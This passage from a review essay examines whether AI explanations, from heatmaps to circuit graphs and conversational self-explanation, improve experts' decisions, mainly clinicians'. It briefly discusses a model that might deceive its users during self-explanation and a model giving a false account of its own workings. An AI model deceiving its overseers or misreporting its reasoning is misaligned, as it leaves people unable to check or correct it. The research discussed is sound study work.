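The question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into oracles and found that simple changes in wording moved the oracles' scores by as much as 10% in either direction. They also found an oracle's fabrications harder to spot than an NLA's, because the oracle can build a plausible answer around the question. If a doctor asks whether age influenced the advice, "yes" is plausible whatever the activation contains. An NLA's unprompted mention of age is stronger evidence.

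Doctors would often want to know what would have changed the model's answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a transcript and asked them to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Agents that could also use an oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools' output often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the researchers think the tools may be more useful for sophisticated ones. Still, a clinic could learn more about the effect of a patient's age by changing it and running the model again, as one clinician interviewed by Mingels and colleagues does.

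### Narrating the specialists' charts

An AI system can also start from the charts that interpretability specialists already use. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that does this for OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. One page shows a heatmap of how much each input word influenced each output word. Another shows which kinds of task a prompt resembles, based on the model's activations. A third shows a circuit graph, made much as Lindsey and colleagues made theirs.

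On each page, ELIA draws the chart and picks out the main data points, such as the most influential words. It sends both to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that accepts images as well as text, which writes the explanation. ELIA then checks the explanation against the underlying data, partly by using the same model again. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the heatmap page picks out "France", and the task page places the prompt close to questions about country capitals. The graph page describes features for grammar and countries in the early layers and for geographical knowledge in the late ones, much of which a reader could have guessed without seeing the graph.

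*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface for interpretability tools. The user uploads a model and asks a question in plain language. A language model rewords the question, software passes it to a suitable tool, and the user gets an interactive chart with an explanation.

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 undergraduates in computer science, each of whom spent about an hour with it. The students answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Those with little experience of language models got an average of 95% right, those with moderate experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant ($p = 0.23$). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system helped reduce barriers to understanding.

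The study cannot support that conclusion, because no group saw the charts without the narration. The students might have scored just as well from the charts alone, or with a written caption. The questions were also too easy to reveal much of a difference, since even the least experienced students missed only about half a question out of nine. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of experience. In interviews, the students were often overwhelmed by the main circuit graph and frequently relied on the person running the session for context, so some of their understanding may have come from that person.

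None of the participants was a domain expert, and the "experts" in the results were students with more experience of language models. A pharmacist may not know what a layer is, as a computer science student does, but might spot a medically absurd step that the student would miss. The questions tested whether students understood the analysis, not whether they could predict the model's next answer or tell whether its last one was right. A stronger study would randomly assign pharmacists to see the model's answer alone, with a graph, or with a graph and a narration, and then have them predict its answers to new messages.

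*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) made the comparison that ELIA's study lacked, although with older kinds of explanation. Its 128 online participants saw seven charts, such as heatmaps and rankings of important variables, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the model's predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. The study did not test whether they understood more. Some of the extra trust may also have come from claims that the charts improve accuracy. The prompt asked for any relevant accuracy improvements, and participants read beside one heatmap that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

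Fluent text can increase trust without improving decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 online participants to predict people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. Some saw only an AI prediction, and others also saw a written explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. People shown neutrally worded explanations followed the AI more often than those shown only its prediction, and much of that increase came when the AI was wrong. The explanations were the language model's own stated reasons and used no information from its internals. Text grounded in those internals might help more, but a pharmacist reading a well-written narration could not easily tell whether it was grounded in them.

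### A model that teaches its user

ELIA gives every reader the same narration, whether or not they know what a layer is. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for explanations that adapt to the user. In "agentic interpretability", a model explains itself in conversation, on its own initiative, and keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands. The user in turn comes to understand the model better. If asked why a message was urgent, the model might first explain to a receptionist what warfarin does, but it would skip that for a pharmacist.

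In one hypothetical example, a chess program that can converse finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces an unfamiliar strategy through puzzles just beyond what the player can solve. In another, researchers alter a model's internals while they talk to it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. The model explains what has changed, and the researchers compare its account with what they did. This "open-model surgery" would let them check the model's account in a way that ordinary conversation does not, but a domain expert would need a specialist to carry it out.

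To test whether a user has learned anything, Kim and colleagues suggest a prediction task much like the one in Barez and colleagues' protocol. For example, a doctor might predict which new messages the triage model will mark as urgent. When nobody can look up the right answer, as with a new chess strategy, the test could be whether the player's rating improves.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the model's cooperation and may be the wrong tool if a model deceives its users successfully. A conversation can also miss important behaviour, so they consider direct inspection of the internals a better fit for high-stakes, safety-critical uses. They are mainly thinking of checks for deception and harmful behaviour, but a clinic's triage model is also safety-critical.

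Evaluation is difficult because the user's replies become part of the explanation. Two doctors who ask about the same output differently may get different accounts of it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to reproduce results and isolate causes. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development. They also suggest asking the model to end each conversation with a written report that other people could check.

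An honest model may still give a wrong explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often lack accurate information about why they behave as they do, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds is probably an example. A model that adapts to its listener could make such mistakes harder to notice. If a cardiologist expects to hear about blood pressure, such a model can easily give an explanation based on blood pressure, which the cardiologist will have little reason to question.

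## Do explanations improve experts' decisions?

A cardiologist can find an explanation convincing and still make the same diagnosis as before, or a worse one. Researchers therefore have to score experts' decisions to learn whether explanations help, and the result depends heavily on what they compare.

Suppose doctors at the clinic judge how urgent 100 patient messages are. They get 70 right working alone, 80 with the triage model's output, and 81 with the output plus an explanation. A study that compared only the first and last conditions would report a gain of 11 messages, but 10 of those come from the model's output. Researchers can see that the explanation added one message only if they also test doctors who get the output without an explanation.

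Nearly all the research concerns heatmaps, scores for input variables, example cases and, less often, named clinical signs. Researchers have hardly ever shown experts a feature list or a graph of a model's internal steps and then scored their decisions. The results therefore apply to mechanistic explanations only by analogy.

### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). The participants made choices that were either right or wrong, such as whether a hotel review was fake, a mushroom was edible or a borrower would repay a loan. Haag converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' $g$:

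$$g = J \times \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two groups' average accuracies, $SD$ is the typical spread between individuals within a group, and $J$ is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If the spread is 10 percentage points, a $g$ of 0.5 means the averages differ by about 5 points.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect ($g$) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
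| Explained AI against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

On average, people who got AI predictions with explanations were about five points more accurate than people who got no help, but less than one point more accurate than people who got the predictions alone. The two averages come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the predictions' exact contribution, but they clearly account for most of the benefit.

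Even the small gain over AI alone may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. A common flaw was too little information about how the researchers assigned people to groups. In the comparison with AI alone, studies at low risk of bias had an average effect of 0.05, which is not statistically different from zero. The average was 0.11 for studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 for those at high risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and narrowly lost statistical significance. In the comparison with no AI, by contrast, the low-risk studies reported the larger gains.

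An average near zero could mean that explanations help a lot in some settings and do harm in others. The results did vary more than chance would predict, which is some sign of this, but most of the variation came from five of the 68 results in the comparison with AI alone. Without those five, the average was 0.10 and the results were fairly consistent.

The bigger problem is that the meta-analysis includes little evidence about domain experts. Most of the tasks needed no professional knowledge, and only one of the samples was medical. Haag also excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next. Reader studies with doctors often have that design, so the meta-analysis leaves out much of the evidence about doctors.

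### The studies with clinicians

The largest collection of that evidence is *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the May 2026 review of 51 studies. About two-thirds of the studies had ten participants or fewer, and the largest tested 118 non-experts rather than clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

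Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported that explanations had a positive effect, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found a negative effect. Trust rose in 24 of 33 studies, and 25 of 33 reported that explanations helped clinicians understand the model.

But the figure for decisions mixes the two comparisons, because the reviewers accepted either "no explanation" or "no AI" as the baseline. A study could therefore count in favour of explanations if doctors did better with predictions and heatmaps together than with no AI, even if the heatmaps contributed nothing.

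In one of the better studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions in turn. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further improvement from the heatmap was not. The reviewers nevertheless listed the study as a positive result for explanations, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, even though 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came from the prediction. If every surgeon read all 25 scans each time, the other 0.8 points amount to about seven more correct readings out of 875. Of the decisions surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% were changes for the worse.

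Other studies that isolated the effect of explanations had similar results. In one, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate when the researchers added coloured saliency maps to the AI's predictions. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with the help of increasingly detailed AI explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. They were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest AI support, and found the detailed ones harder to understand.

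Randomly assigning each doctor to one version avoids the effects of practice. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 31 medical geneticists, who identified genetic syndromes from 18 photos of faces. Each geneticist judged a photo first unaided and then with a model's help. Eighteen saw only the model's predicted probabilities, and their accuracy rose by 5.6 points. The other 13 also saw a saliency map and a score for each region of the face, and their accuracy rose by 3.1 points. Chance could easily have produced the difference between the groups, but with so few participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a benefit of several points.

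The review reports that participants in what appears to be the same experiment were highly satisfied with the explanations, whereas Sümer and colleagues describe the participants as sceptical. Either way, satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. About two-fifths of the reviewed studies relied on a few specialists looking over the explanations or on questionnaires, without testing whether diagnoses changed. One such survey of 97 clinicians found high ratings for trust in Grad-CAM heatmaps and for their understandability.

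Experts can also misjudge their own understanding, so a doctor who misreads a heatmap may well rate it as clear. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, many overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output.

### Emergency physicians in live use

Reader studies leave out much of a doctor's ordinary work, including contact with the patient. In one of the few studies in a working hospital, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while they interpreted chest X-rays for signs of Covid-19. According to the review, the model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

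This result doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmap, because the physicians received it together with the prediction. The combination made no difference, perhaps because they ignored the heatmap, distrusted the prediction, or already had enough information from examining the patient. Another study of patients in ordinary care at three medical centres found that diagnoses improved significantly when AI predictions came with explanations. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations either, unless the doctors also worked with the predictions alone.

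The emergency study shows that a gain in a reader study may not carry over to a hospital. Someone who has agreed to judge images for research will probably look at whatever appears on the screen, while a physician with a full waiting room has less reason to.

### Two studies of dermatologists

Two studies by overlapping research teams got different results from similar explanations. Both asked doctors to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a nevus, an ordinary mole.

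In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect signs that dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion. The model diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two such signs. Its explanations named the signs and outlined where it had found them, so they were closer to a concept bottleneck model's explanations than to a plain heatmap.

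The 116 clinicians in the study worked first without AI, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Their average accuracy, counting melanomas and moles equally, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The gain from the diagnosis was clear, but the further 0.9 percentage points were not statistically significant ($p = 0.34$). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than with AI alone, 34 did worse, and 30 did the same. The clinicians probably had room to improve, because the model had scored 81% on its own test images.

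Compared with AI alone, AI with explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model's by about 18%. They also agreed with the model slightly more often. But their diagnoses were hardly more accurate, so measuring only trust would have made the explanations look successful.

The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find better diagnoses. In the study, 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images with the model's diagnosis and then judged the same images again with explanations. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% ($p = 0.013$), a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

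The team suggests several reasons for the different result. The new model was more accurate, scoring 86.5% on its main test set. It showed only the explanation it was most confident in, whereas the earlier one showed every sign it detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust each time. Any of these changes could matter, but the researchers made them all at once, so their effects can't be separated.

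Some of the gain may also come from taking a second look, because the explanations always came second, on images the dermatologists had already judged. Chanda and colleagues point to radiology research suggesting that doctors remember few of the images they have seen, which makes memory a less likely explanation, but the dermatologists could still have improved through practice. Showing the explanations first to half of them would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of the order. The 2024 study had the same weakness and found no significant gain, which suggests that a second look doesn't automatically produce one.

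The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because a real gain of one or two points would be consistent with both. Calculated from the $p$-values, the 95% interval for the explanation's effect runs from about −1 to 3 points in the 2024 study and from about 0.6 to 5 points in the 2025 study.

It is also unclear which doctors benefit. In the 2024 study, clinicians more deeply involved in dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from explanations than the others. Those who rarely practised it were the most accurate group when they used AI without explanations, and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The 2025 study found no link between experience and benefit from explanations, but it measured years of work as a dermatologist rather than involvement in dermoscopy.

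### Professionals outside medicine

Explanations have not reliably helped professionals in other fields. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity as they decided which internet domains to block as malicious. Explanations did not improve their performance, make the work feel more demanding, or build trust. Participants with domain knowledge trusted the system less after using it with explanations. Their comments suggest that they applied their own criteria and that seeing where the AI drew the line between safe and malicious made them doubt it.

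Lower trust can be appropriate, since an expert who sees that a system uses poor criteria ought to trust it less. But these participants' decisions did not improve, as they should have if the explanations had helped them distrust the system in the right cases.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* found a different kind of benefit in two experiments. In the first, 149 German estate agents chose, for each of four flats, whether to predict the asking price themselves or leave the prediction to an AI whose answer they could not see. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the asking price. Before they started, a randomly chosen group saw charts of how the AI's price estimates depended on each characteristic of a flat, such as its living space. The other agents had the same general information about the AI but no charts.

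Agents overestimated their own accuracy by an average of 29.3 percentage points with the charts and 43.3 points without them. Their own predictions did not improve significantly (14.4% were correct with the charts and 10.8% without), but they handed more flats to the AI and were better at choosing which ones. The second experiment tested whether the effect extended to another field by having 200 finance and insurance professionals predict whether loans would be repaid. The benefit arose mainly when the charts showed that the AI's logic differed from the expert's own.

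This study directly compares explained AI with unexplained AI, and it suggests that an explanation can help experts by making them less sure of themselves. Unlike in the medical studies, the charts described the model as a whole rather than a single output, and the agents could leave the decision entirely to the AI. Doctors usually cannot do that, but a doctor who learned that a model weighs kidney function very differently than they do might ask a colleague for a second opinion on patients with kidney disease.

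### Feedback

The estate agents learned the correct prices only at the end, and participants in most studies of people working with AI get no feedback on individual cases. Without that feedback, studies may underestimate how much explanations can help, because a doctor who never finds out which diagnoses were right cannot learn which explanations tend to accompany errors.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies. Only ten included a condition with feedback, in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The researchers compared the performance of a person with AI to that of whichever did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse, with an average $g$ of −0.31. When they had both, the average was 0.30, although the interval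 of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This fits the idea that people have to learn how to use explanations, but it is weak evidence for it. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and no study compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't. The baseline also differs from Haag's. A doctor working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone because the doctor overrules good predictions, whether or not the AI's predictions come with explanations.

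If feedback turns out to matter, some experts have an advantage because they get more of it. A dermatologist who removes a suspicious mole gets a laboratory result, but a doctor who sorts patients' messages may never learn what happened to the patients.

### Whether the kind of explanation matters

Most of the clinical evidence concerns heatmaps, so other kinds of explanation might help more. The review did find more consistent benefits from examples, such as similar past cases, and from explanations in terms of clinical concepts. But Haag found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation in the comparison with AI alone ($p = 0.49$). In the table of Haag's results, a counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

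| Kind of explanation | Average effect over AI alone ($g$) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or highlighting for parts of the input | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Haag and the reviewers disagree largely because they considered different outcomes. Haag counted only correct decisions, while the reviewers also considered trust, understanding and preference. Their strongest evidence for examples is the study of 118 non-experts, who saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. The counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. That is good evidence about what people like, but the participants were not clinicians, and none of these measures shows that an explanation improved a diagnosis more than the prediction alone would have.

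The clinical studies of examples are much smaller. In one, 16 doctors saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Another gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis and reported better accuracy than with a single prediction. The reviewers think both designs work because they make the doctor weigh alternatives. This is plausible, but two studies with 26 participants in total cannot establish it.

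The largest study of concept explanations in the review, a Danish study of fetal ultrasound, didn't measure whether clinicians' scans improved. The most direct clinical comparison between heatmaps and concepts comes from prostate MRI. In one study, ten radiologists rated heatmap-type explanations poorly because the explanations marked the wrong places, and a companion study with ten radiologists found no gain in detecting tumours. In a third study, seven radiologists did better with concepts they could interact with. The studies also differed in design, so the improvement might have come from the interaction rather than the concepts.

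Haag's result doesn't prove that all kinds of explanation are equally good, either. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or harm, and the analysis left out concept-based explanations. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task. A counterfactual might help someone explore how a model works but hinder a quick yes-or-no judgement. The pooled studies were not designed to test this.

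The kind of explanation clearly affects what people prefer, but nobody has yet shown that it affects how often experts are right. Testing this would take much larger experiments. If the true effect of an explanation is as small as 0.09, a trial in which each person sees only one version would need about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of 0.3 would still take about 175 per group. Testing the same clinicians under every condition, in random order, would require fewer people, but ten clinicians would rarely be enough.

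The amount of explanation may matter as much as the kind. The breast cancer clinicians did worse as the explanations became more detailed, and the dermatologists improved significantly only in the study that showed them a single explanation instead of a full list. This is a particular concern for mechanistic explanations. A graph of a model's internal steps might show a doctor something that no heatmap can, but it often has hundreds of nodes, and the breast cancer clinicians lost accuracy when only a few items were added to the screen.

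## Do explanations help experts notice that a model is wrong?

An explanation that adds little on average could still be useful if it helped doctors notice the few cases where the model is wrong. Average accuracy can't show whether it does, because accuracy can rise while doctors catch fewer errors. Suppose the clinic's triage model is right about 90 of 100 messages. A doctor accepts 80% of its right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones, and always decides correctly after overruling a wrong one. The doctor then gets 77 messages right (72 plus 5). If an explanation makes the doctor more trusting and the two shares rise to 90% and 60%, the doctor gets 85 messages right (81 plus 4) but catches only four of the model's ten errors instead of five.

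*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with written explanations and 69.9% without them. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a much smaller experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who had seen a wrong prediction were right about a third of the time, both before and after they read an explanation of it. Some studies can't detect the problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

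Here too, the results with clinicians apply to mechanistic explanations only by analogy.

### A model built to be biased

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The cases came in three blocks:

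1. Two cases had no AI input. Accuracy here was 73.0%, which served as the baseline.
2. Six cases came with an AI model's ratings for the three diseases. Three of these used a standard model and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.
3. One case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

Chance decided whether a clinician saw the AI's ratings alone (231 people) or with a heatmap of the X-ray (226 people).

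The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, which made the model rate pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong and disregard the predictions.

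The table shows how far accuracy rose or fell from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| AI model | Ratings alone | Ratings with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model (three diseases in each of three cases), and the bias led to about one extra mistake among the nine. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant (the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). The study can't rule out a useful effect, because a recovery of 7.2 points would be almost two-thirds of the loss. Even then, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

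Clinicians who saw no heatmap lost 11.3 points, more than the 9.1 points lost by those who saw one, so the heatmaps did not prevent the loss but did not cause it either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying models instead of explaining them, nevertheless cites the 9.1-point fall while arguing that explanations can be counterproductive.

Most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, as clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. That is the mistake to expect from a model that diagnoses pneumonia in every 80-year-old. Clinicians saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to spot the pattern themselves. They were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and took part through a web survey. They were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better.

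To spot the bias from the heatmap, a clinician had to realise that the highlighted bones reveal the patient's age, and then that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia. A graph in which a feature labelled "patient over 80" led straight to "pneumonia" would show both. This is a good reason to hope that mechanistic explanations would work better, but nobody has repeated the experiment with one. The graph might still fail because pneumonia is more common in old age, so a clinician could accept the link as sound and miss that the model was giving it far too much weight.

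### Boxes and example images

Heatmaps often mark the wrong place, so a cleaner explanation might work better. A team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested this in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024. Three radiologists made the explanations by hand to imitate a high-performing AI. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI, which was wrong about two of them.

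Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the AI's diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named, for comparison.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI's advice was right, explanations with boxes helped physicians more than explanations with example images. When the advice was wrong, roughly three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be chance. The direction of the difference also varied from case to case. When the AI called a normal X-ray pneumonia, 6 of 28 physicians with boxes got the diagnosis right, compared with 11 of 28 with example images. When it mistook a rib fracture for a lung nodule, 6 of 27 with boxes got it right,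 compared with 2 of 31 with example images.

Physicians spent about 19 seconds on the advice with boxes and 23 with example images. They also aligned their diagnoses with the AI's faster when shown boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this speed "simple trust". The physicians' ratings of the advice and of their confidence did not differ significantly between the two formats, so a questionnaire would not have shown the effect.

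Every physician got some kind of explanation, and the researchers did not record the physicians' diagnoses before showing them the advice. The experiment therefore can't show that boxes or example images made physicians worse at catching errors than advice alone would have. Some of the X-rays were also hard to diagnose. Even with correct advice, only 46% of physicians shown example images and 64% of those shown boxes identified the rib fracture.

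When the AI is right three times in four, as in this experiment, about 75% of diagnoses are correct with the boxes and about 70% with the example images. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the boxes. They may well be better for patients, but the hospital would be wrong to count them as a check on the AI.

### Finding a fault before the model is in use

An auditor checking a model before a hospital adopts it can study explanations for hours, while a doctor on a ward has only seconds. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal a hidden fault under the auditor's easier conditions.

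They planted false cues in training images. In one set of hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to read the tag instead of the bones. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They then checked that the model had learned to rely on the cue, using this score for the class $j$ that went with it:

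$$P(\text{prediction becomes } j \text{ once the cue is added} \mid \text{prediction was not } j \text{ before})$$

A model that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty, and one that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

Saliency maps of faulty models highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but maps of normal models often did too, even though those models ignored the tag. The researchers compared the normal models' maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1, the hand X-ray maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound model. The blurred background was hard to detect with TCAV or any of the saliency methods, even for someone who knew about it.

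In a second part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
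|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, saliency maps and TCAV scores lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. That is a sign of doubt, but 3 is the midpoint of the scale. Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores clearly rejected the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that users can use explanations to confirm a visible cue they already suspect. The participants were not experts in the model's field, and a radiologist might see more quickly that a hospital tag should not affect a diagnosis.

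Researchers have sometimes found shortcuts without knowing what to look for. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many unscreened variables in patients' records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. If the hospital's visiting habits changed, the model could misjudge patients' chances of survival.

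This shortcut was easy to recognise because the variable had a name. A heatmap has no label for a blurred background, but a feature list might have one if the model had a feature for blur and somebody labelled it correctly. The auditor would still have to find that feature among thousands of others. The intensive care example is therefore encouraging for audits that use named features, but it provides little evidence about whether a doctor would catch a wrong prediction for one patient.

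### When the explanation is nonsense

An expert should at least notice an explanation that contradicts medical knowledge. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the ten factors that most affected each recommendation, such as a recent blood glucose reading.

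Eight clinicians first worked through 40 cases with normal explanations. They chose a dose unaided, again after seeing the recommended dose, and a third time after seeing the explanation as well, with at least a week between rounds. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The last improvement was not statistically significant, but their confidence rose significantly. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience.

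For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the explanation with a false one by shuffling the factors and their effects. Experts checked that none of the resulting items could be true of even a rare patient. The clinicians did not know about the change. Measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, the benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for the junior clinicians.

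He and colleagues take this as a warning that poor explanations can do harm. The result is harder to interpret as a test of whether clinicians notice errors, because the researchers spoiled the explanation but left the recommended dose unchanged. Ideally, clinicians would have ignored the explanation and kept the dose. But a clinician who saw that the explanation was nonsense could reasonably have begun to doubt the dose too. That clinician would have lost confidence, perhaps moved away from a good recommendation, and scored badly because they noticed the faulty explanation. Reporting accuracy and confidence separately would help distinguish this response from gullibility, as would asking the clinicians what they thought of each explanation.

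The study had only eight clinicians and ten altered cases, which were always shown in the same order. Even so, it shows a risk in any system that produces explanations separately from predictions. A mislabelled feature could lead a doctor to reject a correct answer.

### Safety tests in the wider literature

Most research on explanations in medical imaging does not examine what happens when the AI is wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies, of which 11 addressed this kind of safety and six tested it explicitly. Two of the six reported that explanations made clinicians' decisions safer, two reported the opposite, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The review's results for trust and understanding were much more favourable.

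In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases that the AI had misclassified. The clinicians clearly relied on the AI too much, but only a comparison with clinicians who saw no explanations could show whether the explanations were to blame. The other negative result comes from the breast cancer study, in which more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. In the study with the mixed result, six clinicians' confidence rose when they saw explanations, whether the predictions were correct or incorrect.

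The six tests had fewer than 90 participants in total. In a larger experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. The reviewers left this experiment out of their count because people had designed the explanations by hand.

One favourable result may reflect better detection of errors. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to diseased and healthy lungs, was 83.8% with heatmaps explaining the AI's predictions and 79.1% with predictions alone. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from healthy lungs. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of these with explanations and 68% without. Perhaps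 the heatmaps helped them dismiss the AI's false alarms, since they could see when it had highlighted normal tissue. When the AI misses a lesion, the heatmap has no highlighted area for radiologists to question.

### Why experts miss the errors

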